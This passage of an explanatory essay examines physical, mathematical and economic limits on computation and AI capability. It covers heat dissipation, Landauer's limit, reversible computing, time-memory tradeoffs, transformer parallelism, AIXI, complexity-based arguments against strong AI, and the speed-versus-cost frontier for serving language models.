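The litre-sized machine is extremely parallel. A signal takes about 10¹⁰ times as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip, so distant parts have to work almost independently. In the black hole, the two times are about equal and the computation is entirely serial, but it can store only a tiny fraction as many bits as the litre-sized machine.

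This trade-off between capacity and serial speed is real, but it does not support premise 3, that each further gain requires a larger sacrifice than the last. If the speed per bit is 1 with one unit of memory, adding a second unit lowers it to 1/2, a loss of 1/2, and adding a third lowers it to 1/3, a loss of only 1/6. If the assessor measures time per flip instead of speed, each extra unit of memory adds the same delay.

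### Why faster switching needs more surface

Computers generate heat throughout their volume but can lose it only through their surface. Ho and colleagues' figures for NVIDIA's H100, a leading data-centre chip in 2023, work out at about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. If this is the most heat a cooling system can remove, a solid cube of circuits one centimetre wide could use about 520 watts. A cube ten centimetres wide has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, so it could use about 52,000 watts. Each cubic centimetre of the larger cube would therefore have to run at a tenth of the speed, and a thousandfold increase in capacity would increase throughput only a hundredfold.

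Earley derives the general rule that the total rate of computation in a large conventional computer, which continually erases information, is at most proportional to the computer's surface area. Pipes that carry coolant into the interior do not change this, because the heat still has to pass through the outer surface. The interior can still hold memory if the memory gives off very little heat.

Heat has already changed how companies design chips. Markov recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it was awkward to cool. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processor cores. A circuit's power use grows with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, and slower circuits can work at lower voltages. Several slow cores can therefore do the same work as one fast core with less energy, if the work divides easily. Markov reports that circuits running slowly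 near their minimum voltage may use 100 times less energy. Engineers therefore face a trade-off between serial speed and energy per operation on ordinary chips, well before quantum mechanics limits performance.

### How far present chips are from Landauer's limit

A 1,000-watt chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is about 350 million times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, at room temperature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly put the energy use of modern computers at a billion times this limit.

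This comparison makes the room for improvement look larger than it is, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit result loses up to 16 bits. The circuit also produces and discards many intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any one time. If each of those roughly 480 transistors erases one bit when it switches, the minimum energy is about 480 times Landauer's figure.

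Transistors also need a safety margin, because at energies near Landauer's limit, random thermal motion would keep flipping them. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes another 10 to 100 times as much energy.

| Minimum for a 16-bit operation | Joules | Gap to 10⁻¹² joules |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 350,000,000 |
| 16 bits erased | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 22,000,000 |
| 480 switches, one bit each | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 730,000 |
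| 480 switches with a hundredfold margin | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7,300 |

Comparisons per token exaggerate the room for better hardware even more. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a language model uses about 1.8 joules per token, and that a token carries about 12 bits. Erasing 12 bits takes at least 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the gap is a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹. But producing the token takes about 10¹² operations, each of which erases many bits, so better chips alone could never close that gap. Most of it would remain unless someone found a way to produce an equally good token with far fewer operations, and Landauer's principle does not determine whether that is possible.

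### The limit for conventional silicon

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient the present kind of chip could become. They divide the energy of an operation into two parts, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches, which they also take as the number of wires charged. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. They ignore current that leaks through idle transistors, after calculating that it would normally be a small part of the total.

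An operation on 4-bit numbers might need from 30 to 3,000 switches, and each switch might take from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The wires might be from 12.5 to 190 nanometres long. Ho and colleagues use a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They doubt that complex circuits would work at 0.036 volts, where transistors can in theory still switch, because correcting the errors would probably cancel the energy savings. If every quantity is in the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

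They draw many random combinations from these ranges and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the limit is about 200 times higher, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

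Chip designers have probably used some of that room for improvement already. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI. If efficiency has doubled at that rate since the H100 came out in 2022, roughly a 70-fold improvement remains at the end of 2026, which would take until the early 2040s at the same rate.

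The wires are the hardest part of the calculation to change. Their capacitance per metre has barely changed in one or two decades. Making them thinner raises their resistance and delays the signal, and spacing them further apart makes the chip larger, so signals have further to go. At the H100's clock speed, even light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres per cycle.

Specialised hardware can spend less energy on control circuits because many arithmetic units can share them. But as Ho and colleagues point out, specialisation also limits what the hardware can do. Markov gives the example of video-decoding chips, which are 500 times as efficient as general-purpose ones but often cannot adapt to a new algorithm. Developers can specialise hardware further if AI designs stabilise, but they may miss some of the potential efficiency if the best designs keep changing.

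An energy limit also sets a minimum price for computation. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost only about $3,000, so cheaper manufacturing could greatly lower the total cost. But once chips reached their maximum efficiency, the number of operations per dollar of electricity could rise only if electricity became cheaper.

The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from processing and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. It leaves out optical connections, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing. The 200-fold figure is therefore a limit on one technology, and designers could exceed it by using a different one.

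### Reversible computing and its price in speed

Only erasing information has to dissipate energy, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle run without giving off heat. It might be built from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs and three outputs. A Toffoli gate passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two.

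Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly. The computer keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the program backwards to clear the rest of its memory. This saves energy but takes longer, because it roughly doubles the number of operations, and it needs extra memory while the program runs.

Reducing heat also means running more slowly. A process gives off no heat only if it is infinitely slow. In many reversible designs, the heat from each operation is roughly proportional to the speed. A part running at a tenth of the speed then gives off a tenth of the heat per operation and does a tenth as many operations per second, so it uses a hundredth of the power. For the same total power, a designer could run 100 times as many parts. Together they would perform ten times as many operations per second, but any single chain of operations would take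 ten times as long.

The same reasoning reproduces Earley's rule for large reversible computers. If each part runs at speed r, the total heat is proportional to V × r², where V is the machine's volume. Cooling limits this heat to an amount proportional to the surface area A, so r is at most proportional to √(A/V), and the total rate, V × r, is at most proportional to √(AV). The larger cube in the earlier example had 1,000 times the volume and 100 times the surface area of the smaller one, so its throughput would now be about 316 times as high, instead of 100 times.

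Earley proves that no design can scale better than this, but practical machines are a long way off. One early proposal used perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that the faint gravitational pull of turbulence in nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would mean erasing information, which produces the heat the design was meant to avoid.

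Markov was sceptical of reversible computing in 2014. Some superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had run below Landauer's limit, but they did not appear to scale up. In conventional chips, wires and the circuits that boost signals along them used 30–60% of the energy. If reversible logic eliminated all other energy use, the total would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3. A successful reversible computer would therefore need a new kind of wiring as well as new gates.

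### Attempts to bound intelligence per joule

None of these limits includes a measure of intelligence. To relate energy to intelligence, a theory must also specify how much computation, or how much erasure, a given level of ability requires.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, makes this step by assumption. He scores a system by a weighted sum of its results on a finite list of tasks, and assumes that

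intelligence ≤ α × N

where N is the number of irreversible operations and α is a constant, the most intelligence that one such operation can yield. Landauer's principle says that N irreversible operations take at least N × k_B T ln 2 joules. It follows that a system with intelligence I needs at least I × k_B T ln 2 / α joules. The algebra is simple and correct, but Perrier gives no value for α, so the bound has no number. A better algorithm might also have a higher α, and nothing in the proof says how high α can go.

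Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning involves merging possible futures and overwriting memories, which are irreversible. But Bennett's method applies to planning as much as to any other computation. A reversible computer could work through a million possible futures, copy out the best plan and run backwards to clear the rest. It would still have to dissipate energy to erase any data it finally discarded, but that energy need not grow with the amount of thinking. Perrier acknowledges that the link between irreversibility and intelligence is an assumption and that its generality is unclear.

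Two further problems make the framework hard to use. His formula for the maximum ratio of intelligence to power adds a quantity per second to one with no units, so the result depends on whether time is in seconds or hours. The total score also has a ceiling that comes from the scale, because each task score stops at 1, just as a percentage score stops at 100.

Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, look for a thermodynamic trade-off between storing answers and computing them when needed. They start with a lower limit on the product of energy and time, then set the constant in that limit equal to k_B T ln 2. The two cannot be equal, because the constant is in joule-seconds and k_B T ln 2 is in joules. Storing frequently requested answers and computing rare ones may well save energy, but this derivation does not establish that.

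Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove a narrower and more solid limit. They count the bits of new information about its environment that a system holds in memory after learning. An existing theorem shows that the entropy a learner produces limits how much information it can take in from data, and the system cannot learn more about the environment than the data contain. Together these give a maximum of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat at room temperature.

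The bound holds only if the system reuses its memory and returns to a comparable state after each round of learning. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a reversible circuit supplied with blank memory can copy any number of bits into it while releasing arbitrarily little heat, given enough time. But preparing the blank memory takes energy, so the energy budget has to include that step.

The theorem limits learning, but a system can learn a great deal without becoming much more capable, because a bit of trivia about the environment counts as much as a bit of a general rule. Takahashi and Hayashi say that a high score tends to go with generalisation but does not guarantee success at any goal. Their result limits how efficiently a system can fill its capacity, but does not determine what the system can do with it.

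They also work out a practical example with two language models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger one took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules to train and could compress a test text of a billion tokens by a further 4.5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 0.1 bits per extra joule. This figure can't be compared directly with the thermodynamic limit, which is more than 21 orders of magnitude higher, because the two measure different things. The models' figure depends on the length of the test text, and would be 100 bits per joule if the text were 1,000 times as long.

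The gain from each extra joule is a more useful measure for judging returns. If a model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with exponent α (a different α from Perrier's), this gain is proportional to compute raised to the power −(α + 1). With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, an extra joule brings about one-eleventh as much improvement after a tenfold increase in compute as it did before. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute these diminishing returns mainly to how learning algorithms converge and to engineering losses, because present systems run so far above Landauer's limit that thermodynamics cannot be the cause.

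## Working out what mathematics rules out

The laws of physics allow far more computation than any present machine performs. Mathematics also limits what a given number of steps or a given amount of memory can achieve, and better hardware does not change these limits. Some of them are theorems, while others rest on conjectures that certain problems are hard. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several such conjectures, including one that turned out to be false.

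### Time against memory

The cryptographer Martin Hellman published a classic example in 1980. An attacker has the encrypted form of a standard message and wants to know which of N possible keys produced it. Trying every key takes N steps and almost no memory. Storing the result for every key takes N table entries, but the attacker can then find the key with one lookup.

Hellman's method falls between the two. The attacker encrypts the standard message with some key, converts the result into another key, encrypts the message with that, and so on, which produces a long chain of keys. Only the two ends of each chain go into memory. To find an unknown key, the attacker applies the same procedure to the encrypted message until it reaches a stored end, then returns to the start of that chain and works forward to the key. If the memory holds M chains and the search takes T steps, the best arrangement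 gives

T × M² = N²

With 10¹² possible keys, an attacker who stores 10⁸ chains can search for a key in about 10⁸ steps. Halving the memory quadruples the time to 4 × 10⁸ steps, and halving it again quadruples the time to 1.6 × 10⁹. Building the chains takes about 10¹² steps, so the method saves time only if the attacker uses them many times.

This frontier fits premise 3 of the argument for diminishing returns, because each further saving of memory adds more time than the last, but it describes only Hellman's method. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that any attacker who can only run the cipher, without exploiting its structure, needs M × T to be at least roughly N. With 10⁸ chains, the attacker therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps, a ten-thousandth of what Hellman's method takes. The true frontier could be anywhere between Yao's bound and Hellman's method.

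A more general result limits how much memory any computation needs. In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that a computation of t steps never needs more than about t/log t units of memory. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the upper limit falls from 25 billion units to 6.3 million.

Williams cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier ones, so the computation becomes a tree, with the last block at the root and the blocks it depends on below. The obvious way to work through the tree stores one block's result at each of its t/b levels, which takes t units of memory and so saves none. Cook and Mertz's 2024 algorithm reuses the same memory at every level. It uses about b units for the block and (t/b) × log b to keep track of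 its place in the tree, and the total is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

The algorithm is extremely slow because it recomputes the same blocks repeatedly, and each visit takes time exponential in b. For the trillion-step example, that means 2 raised to a power in the millions. Even Lloyd's litre of light, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, could not finish the computation within the age of the universe.

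The theorem applies to circuits and to multitape Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write on tapes. Williams does not know how to extend it to machines that can jump to any memory address, as ordinary computers do, unless a program can work out the sequence of addresses in advance. Its limit on memory covers only working memory, not the input. A language model's parameters would be part of the input, so the theorem gives no way to store the model's knowledge in less space.

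The known memory saving is much smaller for programs that use random numbers, because the simulation has to reproduce the same random choices each time it recomputes a block. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reduces the memory needed for t steps to about t/√(log t), or 160 billion units for a trillion steps.

Williams's theorem also implies that some tasks that fit in n units of memory take nearly n² steps. If a computer could do every such task within n^1.9 steps, Williams's simulation could do them all in roughly n^0.95 units of memory, but an older theorem shows that some need the full n. One task that takes nearly n² steps is deciding whether a given program will halt without exceeding a given amount of memory. According to *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*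 (2025), few natural problems have a minimum running time proved without extra assumptions.

### Time against program length

A short program can sometimes replace a long one if it runs for longer. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity puts both costs on one scale. For a piece of data x, it is the smallest value, over all programs that output x, of

program length in bits + log₂(running time)

Adding one bit to the program therefore raises the score as much as doubling its running time. A table of the first million decimal digits of π takes about 3.3 million bits. A program that calculates them might take 2,000 bits and 10¹⁰ steps, which gives a score of about 2,033, far lower than the table's.

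The exchange rate between program length and running time comes from the time it takes to find programs. There are twice as many programs of 21 bits as of 20. Levin's search method runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a 20-bit program can solve a problem in a million steps, the method finds the solution within about 2²⁰ × 10⁶, or a trillion, steps, provided it can check solutions quickly. The same rate makes little sense once somebody has the program, because storing another bit takes almost no resources, while doubling the running time doubles the computation needed for every use.

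Making a program as short as possible can make it arbitrarily slow. If a formula limited how slow the shortest program could be, a computer could run every shorter candidate up to that limit and so find the shortest program for any data, which has been proved impossible for any algorithm. Here the exchange rate between length and speed does rise without bound, as premise 3 claims. This has little effect on a designer, who can choose a slightly longer program that runs much faster.

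### Work that extra processors cannot shorten

Suppose a task scrambles a number, then scrambles the result, and so on for a million rounds. If the scrambling has no pattern to exploit, each round must wait for the one before it, so a million processors take as long as one. If each round just adds 3, a single multiplication gives the total to add. Some other tasks that look serial can be split between processors. For example, half a million processors can add up a million different numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

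Most tasks mix serial and parallel work. Amdahl's law, from 1967, gives the speed-up from N processors when a fraction p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a task can be split among processors, ten processors make it 6.9 times as fast, 100 make it 16.8 times as fast and 1,000 make it 19.6 times as fast. The task can never become 20 times as fast, however many processors are used, because the remaining 5% still takes the same amount of time.

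These diminishing returns and their ceiling apply only to the time taken by one fixed task. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger tasks. If the serial part stays the same size and the parallel part grows with the number of processors, 100 processors do about 95 times as much work as one in the same time. Separate copies of an AI system working on unrelated tasks share no serial part, so Amdahl's law does not limit their total output.

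Transformers owe much of their success to processing all the tokens of a training text at once, layer by layer, which suits hardware with thousands of arithmetic units. But the number of layers is fixed, so a single pass has the same number of sequential steps for a hard question as for an easy one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of a fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A single pass of such a transformer therefore cannot evaluate arbitrary logic circuits of every size, in which each gate may depend on the one before, unless L = P. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and L is the class it can solve with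 working memory that grows only logarithmically with that size. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Most theorists believe that L and P differ, but no one had proved it when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues the ones in theoretical computer science and related fields, lists a proof that allowing random choices does not enlarge L, but no proof that L differs from P.

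A model can get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each new token becomes part of the input, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 100,000 layers in succession. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of such steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Because the steps run one after another, a model that uses them to solve a wider range of problems answers more slowly, and extra chips do not remove this trade-off.

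*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, argues that this kind of problem is common, with examples including mathematical reasoning, planning and simulating many interacting bodies. If that is right, adding only parallel compute will help less and less on such tasks, and developers will need to add serial steps too. But the theory behind the hypothesis concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. A model that needs only an approximate answer, or that meets mostly easy cases, may find a shortcut, much as one multiplication can replace a million additions of 3.

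### AIXI, the best possible learner

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns as well as possible from its observations, with no limit on computation. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, given its own actions, and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. It uses the weighted programs to predict the reward from each possible plan, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted reward. It repeats this after each observation. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by construction, and Genewein and colleagues treat the theory built around it as the endpoint of machine intelligence.

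Ray Solomonoff invented the prediction method inside AIXI in the 1960s. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source of the data, including any randomness in it, the method is guaranteed to lose at most about 1,000 bits more in total than a predictor that knew the source from the start, however long the data go on. After a million observations, the average extra loss is at most about 0.001 bits per observation. Returns to data therefore diminish even for an ideal learner, because it soon has almost nothing left to learn, and no predictor can remove the loss caused by the source's randomness.

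The same guarantee allows a system with a lot of stored knowledge to beat the ideal learner for a long time. A rival predictor can get ahead by at most its own length in bits, but a trained language model with 10¹¹ parameters of 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits long. AIXI is an upper bound for an agent that starts with only a preference for short programs. Even that preference depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI perform terribly, for example by leading it to predict that any exploration will be punished.

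No computer can run AIXI. Finding the true weights requires determining which programs will eventually reproduce the observations and which will run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can always do this. A computer can get closer to the true weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot in general determine how close its estimates are.

Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It is limited to programs of up to l bits, each running for up to t steps per decision, so each decision takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If Lloyd's one-litre computer ran for a year and spent a single step on each program, it could get through all programs of up to about 193 bits, the length of 24 characters of text. A thousand such computers would raise that limit to about 203 bits.

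That is an extreme case of diminishing returns, but it comes from trying every program. Language models can have billions of parameters because training improves all of them gradually instead of testing each combination. Practical approximations to AIXI also avoid the full search, but are less general. Veness, Ng and colleagues built one in 2011 that considered only a restricted family of environments and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone. The computation needed to approximate AIXI therefore depends mostly on how wide a range of environments the agent must handle.

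### The argument that hard problems keep AI weak

Some writers have argued from complexity theory that AI can never become much more capable than people. The theory sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with their size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, is NP-hard. The best known method guaranteed to find that tour takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so a thousand times as much compute allows only ten more cities.

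The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument from essays by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold. In brief:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to perform are in hard classes such as NP-hard.
2. An agent can solve problems in these classes only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Slightly larger problems bring only slightly greater rewards.
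5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even the best AI will make little difference.

Naam also calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. The calculation also seems inconsistent with its starting point. If a team of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2, that mind, doing twice as much design work in the same time, can build one of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83. The next would reach 3.36, and the series would approach 4.

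Even that ceiling depends on each generation starting its design work from scratch. If designers can build on earlier work, intelligence rises by an equal amount in each period, without limit, under the same squared difficulty. Gwern also objects that Naam holds computing resources fixed, which is fair for a question about fixed compute but makes the result much weaker as a forecast.

### How hard the problems really are

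Premise 1 is true only of exact solutions to the worst cases. Gwern notes that researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, although a search taking 2ⁿ steps could not get far beyond 100 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that proving a problem NP-hard used to be a reason to give up, but good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases.

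Approximation has limits too, and the October 2026 results made them firmer. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard. This limit, too, concerns the worst networks, and a program may do much better on the ones people care about.

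Hardness conjectures can also be wrong, as Gwern warned. The exponential time hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above 0. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still 0.97n for a million variables. The new method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

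Other results from the same autumn set firm limits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the table's size. A limit on matrix multiplication is more relevant to AI because language models spend most of their operations on it. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, a better method could therefore reduce the number of steps by a factor of up to about 1,000, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make such methods useless in practice. Developers could get past the limit only by accepting approximate products, exploiting patterns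 in the matrices or designing models that need less multiplication.

The largest question, whether P equals NP, was still open on 3 December 2026. Aaronson feels that a proof they differ is not far off, while Fortnow does not expect to see one. An answer might matter less for AI than it seems. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that existing solvers and neural networks could handle the problems people care about even if P differs from NP.

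Agents can also change the problem. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person until somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Two agents can also differ in how well they handle the same hard problem. Myhrvold used hard mathematics as an example of work that would remain for people, and chess and Go as games that computers already played at superhuman level. But Go is also extremely hard in the complexity theorist's sense, and AI has since helped to prove new mathematical results.

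Premises 4 and 5 fail most clearly in competition. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in one game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Likewise, a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent may gain a great deal by cutting its costs by 1–2%.

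Compounding helps less when the reward depends on the size of the problem solved rather than on beating a rival. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors keep doubling, so halving the initial error extends a forecast by about the time an error takes to double. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller therefore extends the forecast by only about ten doubling times.

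## Tracing speed against cost for a running model

The clearest trade-off in current AI is between the speed and cost of running a single finished model, and it arises well short of the physical and mathematical limits. A company can make the model answer each user faster, but each token then costs more. The answers stay the same, so the comparison doesn't require a score for intelligence, and speed and cost both have ordinary units. On a fixed stock of chips, a higher cost per token also means fewer tokens in total, so tracing speed against cost also traces the frontier between serial speed and throughput.

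Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, by Ege Erdil, derives this frontier from four properties of the hardware. They are how fast a chip does arithmetic, how fast it reads its memory (memory bandwidth), how much data the connections between chips carry per second (network bandwidth), and how long even the smallest message takes to travel between chips (network latency).

### One chip and one user

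To produce each token, a chip has to read all of a dense model's weights (its parameters) from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 reads roughly 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it takes about 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights once, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes far less time. A token needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ a second at this precision, so the work takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so making them faster would not noticeably speed up the output. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bottleneck in cars and robots, where a model usually handles one request at a time.

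### What batching gains

A company can use the idle arithmetic units by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. For a batch of b users, the time per token is the longer of two times:

time per token = max(weights in bytes / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × b / operations per second)

In the example, the two are equal at about 300 users. Up to that point, each user still gets 48 tokens a second as more are added, while the chip's total output rises from 48 tokens a second to about 14,000. At a rent of $2 an hour, the cost of a million tokens falls from $11.60 to about 4 cents. Beyond 300 users, everyone waits longer and the cost stops falling.

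In this simplest case, speed and cost do not trade off. A batch of 300 is as fast as any smaller batch and as cheap as any larger one, so the frontier is a single point.

The simple case leaves out working memory, which each user needs separately. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes of it for every token of text. The 10 gigabytes left over on an 80-gigabyte chip would therefore hold about 28,000 tokens, or fewer than 100 for each of 300 users, so the company would need more chips just to hold the conversations.

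Long texts also take time to read back. With 100,000 tokens of text, Mistral Large 2 must read 36 gigabytes of working memory for each new token it writes. Its weights fill about 244 gigabytes, so with seven or more such users the chips spend more time reading working memory than weights. Epoch AI calculates that reading the working memory alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, and a larger batch does not reduce this cost. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, compresses its working memory to about 60 kilobytes per token, but its attention mechanism then needs about four times as much arithmetic.

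Mixture-of-experts models also gain less from the first few extra users, because different tokens are routed to different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single user's token requires reading about 3% of the expert weights, while a batch of 100 tokens requires reading about 96%.

### What eight chips gain

A company can exceed 48 tokens a second by splitting the weights across several chips that read their shares at the same time. Eight chips would finish reading them in 2.6 milliseconds, allowing 383 tokens a second if the chips never had to communicate.

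But every layer of the model contains four matrix multiplications that must happen one after another, and after each one the chips have to combine their partial results. Llama 2 70B, an open model of this size from Meta, has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token. Epoch AI assumes that a message takes about one microsecond to pass from one chip to the next. If engineers cut each matrix both lengthwise and crosswise, an exchange among n chips involves groups of only about √n, and the messages go round each group twice. For the example, this gives

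time per token = 320 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + 20.9 milliseconds / n

The first term grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks. With a batch of 300 and the same rent, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading (ms) | Communicating (ms) | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0 | 48 | $0.039 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 171 | $0.044 |
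| 8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 264 | $0.056 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 310 | $0.096 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 208 | $0.573 |

The model runs 5.5 times as fast on eight chips as on one, and each token costs 45% more. Going from eight chips to 16 adds only 46 tokens a second and raises the cost per token by another 71%. Speed peaks at about 16 chips. With 64 chips, the model runs slower than with eight and costs ten times as much per token.

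Premise 3 of the argument for diminishing returns, that each further gain costs more than the last, is therefore true of this frontier when cost is measured in dollars, because of network latency. Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in 2022 that without this latency, a company could quadruple the speed by using eight times as many chips, while only doubling the cost per token, and could do this repeatedly without limit.

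### When large batches slow everyone down

The table assumes that the connections between chips have unlimited bandwidth. Epoch AI shows that even the highest speed then costs only about three times the minimum. Real frontiers cover a much wider range of costs because network bandwidth is limited too.

The chips read the weights once for a whole batch, but they have to exchange separate results for every user. With a batch of 100 and a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers, sending the data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange on a standard eight-chip NVIDIA server. If all 320 exchanges are this size, that adds 5 milliseconds per token, which is more than reading the weights and the latency combined. A batch of ten adds 0.5 milliseconds.

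| Eight chips | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 100 | 114 | 11,400 | $0.39 |
| Batch of 10 | 234 | 2,300 | $1.90 |

Cutting the batch from 100 users to ten doubles each user's speed, but the same eight chips produce only a fifth as many tokens per second. On eight chips, batch size therefore trades speed against throughput, which it did not do on a single chip.

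### The main results of the full calculation

Epoch AI's full calculation also assumes that chips sustain only 75% of their rated memory bandwidth and 70% of their rated arithmetic speed, and that every exchange has a fixed starting delay. In that calculation, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter reaches its highest speed, 152 tokens a second, on 24 H100s. This is about half the peak in the simple table.

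Better chips raise this maximum slowly. NVIDIA's V100, two generations older, reaches 105 tokens a second, and the A100, one generation older, reaches 132. Each generation makes serving roughly 25% faster at the same cost per token. Doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by at most 20% when texts are short, because the delays between chips remain.

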